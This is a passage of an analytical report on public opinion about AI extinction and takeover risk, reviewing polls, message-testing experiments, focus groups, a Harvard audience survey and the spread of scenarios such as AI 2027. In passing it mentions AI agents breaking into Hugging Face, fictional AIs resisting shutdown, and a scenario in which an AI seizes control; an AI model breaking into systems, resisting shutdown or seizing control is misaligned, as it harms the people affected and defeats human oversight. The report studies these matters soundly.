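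It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the link remained when the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition still may not have caused the vote, because voters who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres during the campaign.

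The effect could be weak, as Republican voters show. Most people who identified as Republicans told the exit pollsters that they didn't want a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. Before the election, Pew Research Center had found that 44% of voters who preferred Republican candidates disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, but only 26% disliked them a lot, compared with 58% of those who preferred Democrats. Questions like this one, and Quinnipiac's about guardrails, describe a candidate by a single position, but real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as petrol prices.

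Voters were much more decisive when they could vote on data centres separately from candidates. According to Talking Points Memo, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting construction, including a complete ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. A shortage of data centres could slow AI development, so people who feared a takeover had a reason to support these measures, but so did people who only wanted to protect the local water supply.

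## Experiments on what warnings do to people's beliefs

Randomised experiments come closer than polls to showing how much of people's fear of AI comes from warnings of catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in three experiments. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting any answers.

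The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as biased decisions, and a third read about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

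Participants then rated up to three things: whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely those outcomes were within ten years (likelihood), and how much they would matter if they happened (impact). In the first experiment, they rated only capability, but the question also mentioned likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

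The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings:

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability for existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability for present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability for present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
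| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of the tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard. Only three changes in the table meet it: the rises of 0.28 and 0.25 in the first row and 0.18 in the third.

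A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point while the rest stay where they were. The effect is modest, but readers saw only five headlines. On the ten-point scale, the effect on the same belief was proportionally a little more than half as large, and it did not meet the stricter standard.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics object that extinction warnings might draw attention away from AI's present harms. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, argued that these warnings distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. If it holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should rate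 present harms as less likely or less serious than people who have read nothing.

After people read about extinction, six of the seven changes in their ratings of present harms were increases, including the only one that met the stricter standard. Such warnings may make AI seem more powerful, for both good and ill.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms in May 2024, which narrowly missed the stricter standard. It did not reappear in June, when the estimate was slightly positive. The gap between the two results is wider than chance would usually produce, although one such gap is not surprising among so many results. The experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, and each rated one random present harm, whereas the June participants were all American and rated every harm. It is therefore still unclear whether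 British readers react differently.

The experiment found no effect, and it was large enough to show that any distraction among these American readers was very small. The published estimates and p-values for June imply margins of error of 0.25 to 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the three ratings.

Participants in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if taken literally, because extinction would be much worse than harms such as job loss. But the scale stopped at 10, so anyone who gave a present harm an 8 could not rate extinction far above it. The impact ratings are therefore probably a poor measure of how people would weigh the two.

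By 2024, the news had also carried warnings about AI and extinction for a year, including coverage of the one-sentence statement of May 2023, so even the group that read nothing in the experiment had been exposed to them. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the idea. A society where nobody had ever raised it might worry more or less about present harms.

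The harder part of Baker's claim concerns regulators. One person can rate both extinction and biased hiring software a 9, because worrying about the first does not leave less worry for the second. Institutions, however, have limited space, time and money. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on takeover cannot give the same million to research on facial recognition. Extinction warnings could therefore draw money and attention away from present harms without changing any reader's mind about them.

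Warnings could also have the opposite effect if fear of a takeover led to a testing law that also caught biased AI systems. To find out, researchers would have to follow grants, news coverage and bills over several years and work out what would have happened without the warnings. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

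### What people say would move them to act

Campaigners need people to act on their beliefs, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, therefore tested willingness to act in a preregistered trial published in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On the resulting index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of any harm tested.

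A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares each harm with the most effective one. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it, or that reading about it had no effect.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing a petition during a survey takes very little effort. The overall figure also doesn't isolate the effect of any one text, which would require comparing signatures between people who read different texts, or between readers and people who read nothing.

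Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Harms that are happening now and harms to other people were also more strongly linked to action than distant ones. Researchers cannot assign anger at random as they can assign a text, so the findings don't establish that campaigners could prompt action by making people angry. People who were already inclined to protest may also get angry more easily.

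Extinction had also come last in an American test five months earlier. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, ran the project together. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling.

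Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with what Trippenbach and colleagues call modest engagement. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. The weapons theme is close to catastrophic misuse, so misuse ranked above takeover here, as it does in polls. The weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

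This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people who would rate everything 8 out of 10 have to choose. But a ranking cannot show whether the message in last place works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 40% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 35%. If most people found the jobs message a little more compelling, the extinction message could rank far below it while being nearly as useful to a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues write that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but their test had no control group that saw no message, and it gave participants no opportunity to act.

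Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message about AI as a bad therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

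People don't always predict correctly which messages will motivate them. LSE describes a study of climate advertisements in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but when the researchers showed advertisements to 350,000 people on social media, urgent and directive ones did better. Something similar could be true of warnings about AI, and a field test with real advertisements would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

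### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a psychological theory from the 1980s, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this account, readers who learn that AI may kill everyone protect themselves by dismissing the message.

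The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every four months is 64 times as large after two years, but someone who extends the first four months' growth in a straight line expects it to be only seven times as large. An intelligence explosion involves growth at least this fast, so a person with this bias will find the scenario unrealistic.

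The third is that people take in information better when they can connect it with their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Many people have lost a job or worried about a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films such as *The Terminator* may make the idea feel like entertainment.

The message test measured none of these barriers. It did not record how anxious respondents were about death, how well they understood doubling, or whether a message reminded them of their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the barriers from research on other subjects, but the Centre for Future Generations' summary of their paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, presents the message test as validating the paper's findings. The test supports, at most, the ranking that the barriers are supposed to explain.

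Some of the results don't fit the first barrier well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. In focus groups, the theme of children came second, and people who raised it repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture how it would happen, which fits the third barrier better.

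People may also be less willing to act against extinction by AI simply because they think it is less likely than other harms, with no psychological barrier involved. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did think it was less likely, and someone who considers job losses nearly certain and extinction remote has a good reason to sign the petition about jobs first. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask respondents how likely they think each harm is, then check whether those who consider extinction likely are still less willing to act against it than against other harms.

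### Experts and deadlines

Field's survey of AI experts included a small test of whether a good explanation changes the minds of people with the technical background to follow it, as it should if misunderstanding were the main obstacle. Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued past a short reading that the survey software assigned at random. The reading was either one of three warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a baseline *Wired* article about blocking the malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated or that people can always turn AI off.

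Their answers shifted only slightly towards more concern, and the shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not measurably change their answers more than the other texts did.

Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm, coherent worldviews that a short text won't change, but the sample is too small to tell. About 22 people read each text. If their answers varied as much after reading as before, the average final ratings for two texts would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it could still have missed effects the size of Hoes and Gilardi's. People who have just written down an opinion may also repeat it to seem consistent.

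The written comments are more informative. One respondent objected that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and compared this with predicting transistors too small for physics to allow. That respondent understood exponential growth but doubted that it would continue, which is a factual disagreement rather than a bias.

Telling people that AI's effects will come sooner doesn't make much difference either, at least where jobs are concerned. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts that AI would transform the economy as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Shorter timelines made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers surveyed 2,440 American adults in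 March 2024 and did not test whether it matters who makes the forecast.

This seems to conflict with Social Change Lab's finding that people respond more to harms that are close in time. But readers can check a harm that is already happening against what they see around them, whereas they have to trust the forecaster to believe a forecast, even one with an early date. Warnings of a takeover within two years are forecasts, so Menon and Zhang's result is probably the better guide to how people respond to them, even though it concerns jobs.

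### Belief, concern and willingness to act

The experiments are easy to confuse because they all seem to test whether warnings "work". They measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Main outcome | Result for extinction or short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Beliefs about what AI can do, how likely harms are and how much they matter | Slightly stronger belief that AI can cause existential harm |
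| Social Change Lab | 3,467 in the UK | Willingness to act | Lowest of the harms tested |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | Choice of most and least compelling message | Lowest of six themes |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 in the US | Worry about jobs and views on policy | Slightly more worry, no clear change on policy |
| Field | 87 AI experts | Agreement with nine statements | No significant change |

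The results for extinction are compatible, because a headline can make people slightly more likely to believe that AI might destroy humanity without making extinction their preferred reason for writing to a politician. Polls of voters show the same gap between what people believe and what they prioritize.

The two tests of willingness agree on what ranked lowest but not on what ranked highest. Environmental harm led in Britain and jobs led in the United States, partly because the American test had no environmental messages. The Seismic Foundation's focus groups also complicate the American result for jobs, since participants cared about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not as something to take up with a politician.

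None of these studies shows that a change in belief or willingness lasts. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had just read the headlines with people who had not, and no participant returned for a later experiment. Field acknowledges that he did not check whether changes in opinion would last, and Menon and Zhang carried out a single survey. An effect of a quarter of a point could fade by the next day or add up over months of similar headlines, and a single reading cannot show which is more likely.

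How researchers measure change matters at least as much as what people read. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave people educational material on catastrophic risks and found that 79% reported being more concerned after an average of three minutes. This figure relies on people's own accounts of how they had changed, and participants can easily guess which answer an organiser hopes for. Hoes and Gilardi's seemingly much smaller effects deserve more trust because they compared the ratings of separate groups instead of asking people whether they had changed their minds.

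### The objection to testing messages

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks some of this research should worry the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey people to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by a British group he does not name, and his description matches Social Change Lab's trial.

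Ng fears that lobbyists, politicians and companies will spread the winning messages whether or not they are accurate. He argues that public opinion of data centres is already much worse than their environmental record deserves, and that some businesses blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. He draws a parallel with nuclear power, writing that oil companies encouraged exaggerated fears of it, which led to more air pollution and millions of early deaths.

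Similar criticism had circulated for some time. The AI newsletter Ben's Bites summarised a piece by *AI Panic* blogger Nirit Weiss-Blatt about groups that tested which accounts of extinction most convinced people of different ages, sexes and political views. An *AI Panic* entry listed by Reletter says campaigners have since turned to other harms because extinction did not resonate with people.

People who test messages defend the work as a way to help the public be heard. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Social Change Lab pointed out that majorities already worry about AI and support regulation but rarely do anything about it. It wanted to give campaigners and their funders evidence on how to get these people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that without public pressure the technology lobby will largely decide policy. Both arguments predate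 Ng's article, so neither is a direct reply to him.

Neither group is neutral. In an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab offered its research as a guide for a future AI safety movement. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to action. They also wrote the messages they tested, and had already concluded that extinction was a poor theme. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the two groups both found that extinction ranked last, despite working in different countries with different methods. But the research should be repeated by people who aren't involved in campaigning.

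Ng's objection is strongest against the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They want campaigners to mobilise people over jobs and children, then turn that pressure into safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may not realise that its organisers are mainly worried about extinction. But the plan is public, and the parent may want those audits for their own reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could stall at small measures such as age limits on chatbots.

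Ng is less convincing when he writes that his community "beat back" the extinction argument. Concern about extinction by AI barely changed from April 2023 to April 2026 in YouGov's American polls. The British trial showed that extinction is a weak reason to act, but it didn't show that people have stopped believing in it.

A message test measures how persuasive a claim is, not whether it is accurate. Environmental harm would have scored 100 in Britain even if data centres did less damage than participants imagined. The same is true when an AI company tests slogans about curing diseases, and in both cases someone other than the campaigner has to check the claim.

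## Focus groups and audiences: how people reason about the scenarios

Polls and message tests record which answer people choose but seldom how they reached it. Two small studies from 2026 looked more closely at people's reasoning. In one, an American messaging firm had conservatives and liberals react line by line to a script about AI risk. In the other, a Harvard University audience estimated the probability of catastrophe before and after a talk on the subject.

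### The dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm's clients include trade associations and advocacy groups, according to *Do Something*, Haverford College's profile of its founder, Rich Thau.

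In a dial test, participants turn a hand-held dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they like or agree with what they hear. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* explains that the equipment reads every dial once a second and the moderator writes down the group's average at the end of each sentence, so the client can keep, scrap or revise it. The ratings are anonymous and come before any discussion, so a talkative participant is less able to sway the others. But a dial captures only a momentary reaction, and someone may turn it up for a vivid sentence that they don't believe an hour later. In a group of ten, one person moving from 50 to 90 raises the average by 4 points.

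The script began with problems that participants already recognised, such as job losses and harm to children. It then covered future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm and AI threatening humans by itself, and ended with proposed regulations. In July, the case for taking the future dangers seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

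For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. The account made dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July seem plausible. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

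This result is suggestive, but the published summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so nobody outside the firm can check how large the effect was. Its cause is also uncertain. Replacing the warnings removed three businessmen whom conservatives may distrust and added a real event, and either change alone could have helped.

The August script differed in other ways too. It acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious had expected that agreement about present problems would make people more receptive to warnings about future ones, so the stronger opening may have contributed. A better test would randomly assign people in the same week to one of four scripts, with the executives' warnings, the break-in,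 both or neither.

The research was meant to build a persuasive case for regulation. Engagious also tested an opposing, optimistic script, and participants did not believe its promises of enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. The firm itself says that this script contained many weak arguments. A fair test of optimism would need a script written by someone who believes in it.

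In July, participants already supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Polls also find very high support for regulation, so persuading people that a catastrophe is plausible may add little to it. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

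Some conservative men also worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Polls that cover only an American slowdown do not record this position.

### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

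The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value. The next midpoint above 50% was 70%, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved to a higher range and 6 moved to a lower one.

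The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Previous exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about them, so the "newcomers" were mostly people who knew a little. The fall among experts came from two people. Even if experts were as likely to move up as those who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up. The data therefore support the claim that experience made people less likely to change their views, but not the claim that the event made experts less worried.

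The survey asked about previous exposure only after the event, which could also have affected the pattern. People who had just changed their minds might decide they hadn't known much before, while people who heard nothing new might decide they had already known a lot.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have engaged more with the objections, such as the argument that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's arguments. Hearing them earlier had not made the experts more worried than the rest of the audience, since all the groups gave similar estimates at the start. By the end, people with less exposure gave higher estimates than people with more. Newcomers may therefore have raised their estimates too far, and some of the increase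 might fade as they hear more of the debate. A later survey of the same people could test this.

The audience was far from typical. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of only 5% for a similar question. But the Harvard version of that question was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded", so even someone who answered 70% might expect governments to prevent the catastrophe.

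The study had no control group that answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If people were merely wavering, about as many should have moved down as up, and a split as lopsided as 29 to 6 would happen less than once in ten thousand times. But the arguments may not have been the only cause. Spending an hour thinking about extinction in a room full of worried people could raise estimates, as could a wish to agree with the speaker, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the result exaggerates the effect. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

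Learning more about AI does not always make people more worried. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes a Deliberative Poll, which surveys people before and after they learn about an issue in depth. This poll did have a control group, and participants became more supportive of public authorities using AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole decisions after learning how it might be used. The poll covered ordinary uses of AI rather than catastrophes, so its result is compatible with the earlier one. The effect of information probably depends on its subject and on who selects it.

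### Real examples and the people who give warnings

The conservatives in the dial tests had good reason to want more than the executives' word, because outsiders can't yet check a forecast the way they can check whether a break-in happened. Still, a listener who goes straight from the break-in to human extinction skips most of the steps in the takeover argument.

One argument that Koçak and colleagues collected from podcast guests is that people become complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can make a danger seem impossible when there are no examples of it, or imminent after a single dramatic one.

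Public First predicted that public alarm could rise very rapidly as the dangers of AI became more concrete. The dial tests fit this prediction, but only among people who had just heard a moderator explain the break-in. A month after it happened, most participants had not heard of it, so a real example does not change public opinion by itself.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April. Respondents heard Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then said whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about.

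People therefore judge a warning separately from the person who gives it, as the overlap between fear and distrust in Quinnipiac's poll also suggested. Engagious presented Musk, Altman and Amodei together, so its results cannot show which of them conservatives discounted, or whether conservatives would have listened to someone with no financial interest in AI.

### Science fiction as a reference point

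After hearing about the break-in, participants in the August dial tests brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious notes that the script may have encouraged this by mentioning Hollywood. The list shows that people readily recall these stories, but not that their fears come from the stories.

People seem less likely to mention films when nobody prompts them. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is nearly the same as the term they were asked to describe, and two named *The Terminator*. However, a question about machines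 taking over might have prompted more people to mention films.

The idea of a takeover was much more familiar than those 14 answers suggest. Cave and colleagues asked about eight common stories about AI, including one in which computers become "more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had come across this takeover story, 45% were concerned by it and 30% thought it likely to come true. More were concerned about people relying too much on machines and about people preferring AI to human company (51% each). Among people with less education and income, 39% knew the takeover story, against 47% of the rest. This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

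Two podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues argued that a century of stories about robot uprisings has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and that the fear is therefore not a rational assessment of the risk. The stories may have had that effect, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can get an idea from a film and still have good reasons to believe it. Some of the films even include a version of one step in the serious argument, that an AI might resist being shut down. In *2001*, the computer HAL turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it, and in the *Terminator* series the military system Skynet attacks humanity after its operators try to shut it down.

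In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that popular stories mislead the public about what AI can do by presenting it as either a menace or a cure for everything. The study did not test how the stories affect people.

Campaigners disagree about whether to avoid the comparison with films. In a forum post, the blogger skluug argues that they should accept it and say that, apart from the time travel, Skynet is what people worried about AI risk have in mind. The comparison is easy to understand, but it may lead people to expect armed robots, when an AI attack could take place entirely inside computer networks. The public may need little persuading that the technology is possible. Public First found that 65% thought an AI much smarter than humans was possible, and that people did not put it in the same category as time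 machines.

### Hypothetical questions and the meaning of control

Some people will not reason about the scenarios. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a canvasser who worries about AI and two friends questioned 101 people on doorsteps, in parks and on the street. One man would not say whether companies should develop superhuman AI, arguing that AI already exists and his opinion would change nothing. He compared the question to "asking whether I want the grass to be pink". A couple of others refused because they thought superhuman AI was impossible. Some people who were excited about AI also seemed to doubt that it would ever be superhuman, but they became worried when asked to imagine that it was.

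Lack of concern in a poll can mean that someone thinks superhuman AI would be safe, or that they don't expect it to exist. The canvasser had strong views and often chose which answers to read out, so was not a neutral interviewer. But the conversations exposed misunderstandings that an online poll would hide. Some people who hated AI said they would be less likely to vote for politicians who favoured "limits on developing more powerful AI", apparently because they remembered only the last few words of that phrase.

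"Losing control" is similarly ambiguous. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a campaign volunteer in New York reports that most voters who stopped to talk were willing to discuss the possibility that "we could lose control over it". A commenter replied that ordinary voters take this to mean control by large companies, governments and employers, and would think of AI taking over the world only in connection with a film. Neither the volunteer nor the commenter had systematic evidence, but the objection is a good reason to ask people what they mean before concluding that they fear a takeover.

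In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans an open question about what they would say to the leaders of AI companies. About 20% raised long-term existential risk themselves, while 63% talked about everyday uses. The existential risk category also included AI "being weaponized". The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for the whole country. It is less than half the share who say they are concerned when a YouGov poll asks about extinction directly.

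In May, Thau moderated two online focus groups with 12 swing voters from North Carolina and said they felt there was little they could do about AI and hoped that political leaders would step in (Lopez, 2026, *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to*). One of them, Steve M., would ideally like AI "shut down" but thought that unlikely, so he wanted world leaders to regulate it together, and many of the others agreed.

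When Cave and colleagues asked people in Britain, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought nobody could stop the technology, while others said companies and politicians never listened to people like them. But these answers predate ChatGPT and concern influence over AI in general, not whether voting would make a difference.

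## How takeover scenarios spread online

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI research and, in one of two endings, seizes control of the world. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. A YouTube video retelling the story had passed 10 million views by March 2026, so many people who know the story have probably never read it.

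A takeover scenario usually starts as a long text for readers who already follow AI. Newsletter writers and forum users recommend it and argue about it. Podcasters interview the writers, video makers turn the text into a film, and users make clips and memes. Eventually reporters and politicians start discussing it. The order varies. For example, a politician may read the original, or a newsletter writer may promote a video. At each stage, somebody decides what to keep, drop and add.

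### Amplification and attenuation

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public alarm. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that a message passes through a series of transmitters, each of which strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others, and adds or deletes a few. These transmitters, which they call amplification stations, include scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and a person's own friends.

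Despite its name, the framework also covers attenuation, in which a risk attracts too little attention. The 1988 examples include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. The main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anybody, but the accident led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. Such effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled a contaminated cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of that cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

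Four features of a message can make a risk seem larger: volume, open disagreement among experts, drama, and symbols. Repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others, while expert disagreement makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Adding or removing symbols, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy, may have the most powerful effect. The obvious symbol for AI takeover is the Terminator.

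Events also differ in what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, meaning what they seem to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause widespread alarm, because it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the technology and that worse accidents may follow.

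An early test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shaped their social and economic effects. Those events had all happened, whereas a takeover scenario starts as a piece of writing.

The framework has a weakness that matters especially for AI. According to an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, critics have long asked whether the coverage of a risk is amplified or the risk itself. Calling coverage exaggerated requires an independent measure of the danger, and AI experts have not agreed on one. The framework is still useful for describing how versions of a story differ, but not for judging which is closer to the truth.

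### Retelling in an experiment

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested what happens to a message about risk when people pass it on. They arranged 154 people in 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. That person saw only the message and wrote a new one, and so on. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, and in one the sixth person also read the original articles.

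Messages became more negative as they moved along the chains. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Participants' own ratings of the risk rose by an average of about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between the topics.

In the nuclear chains, a statement also had about a 37% chance of being lost each time someone retold the message. If caveats were lost at the same rate, only about one in ten would survive five retellings (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10).

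Rereading the original articles reduced the share of statements people distorted to 20%, against 61% in the other branch, but did not make their messages detectably less negative. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm a frightening rumour by linking to the source. With only seven chains per topic, though, a moderate reduction in negativity could easily have gone undetected.

The evidence that dreaded topics are especially prone to this drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Negativity rose significantly in the nuclear chains and not in the food chains, but the two trends did not differ significantly when compared directly. The study is better evidence that retelling makes messages more negative in general.

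An AI takeover would be uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, which are the features Jagiello and Hills use to define a dreaded risk. But their participants had to write something to pass on, whereas most people online pass nothing on. A takeover story is also frightening from the start, so as people retell it, it is more likely to lose its expressions of uncertainty than to become more negative.

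### *AI 2027* among its first readers

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents gradually take over its research. The resulting intelligence explosion lasts about a year. In the "race" ending, an AI system takes control. In the "slowdown" ending, people rein in a disloyal system called Agent-4.

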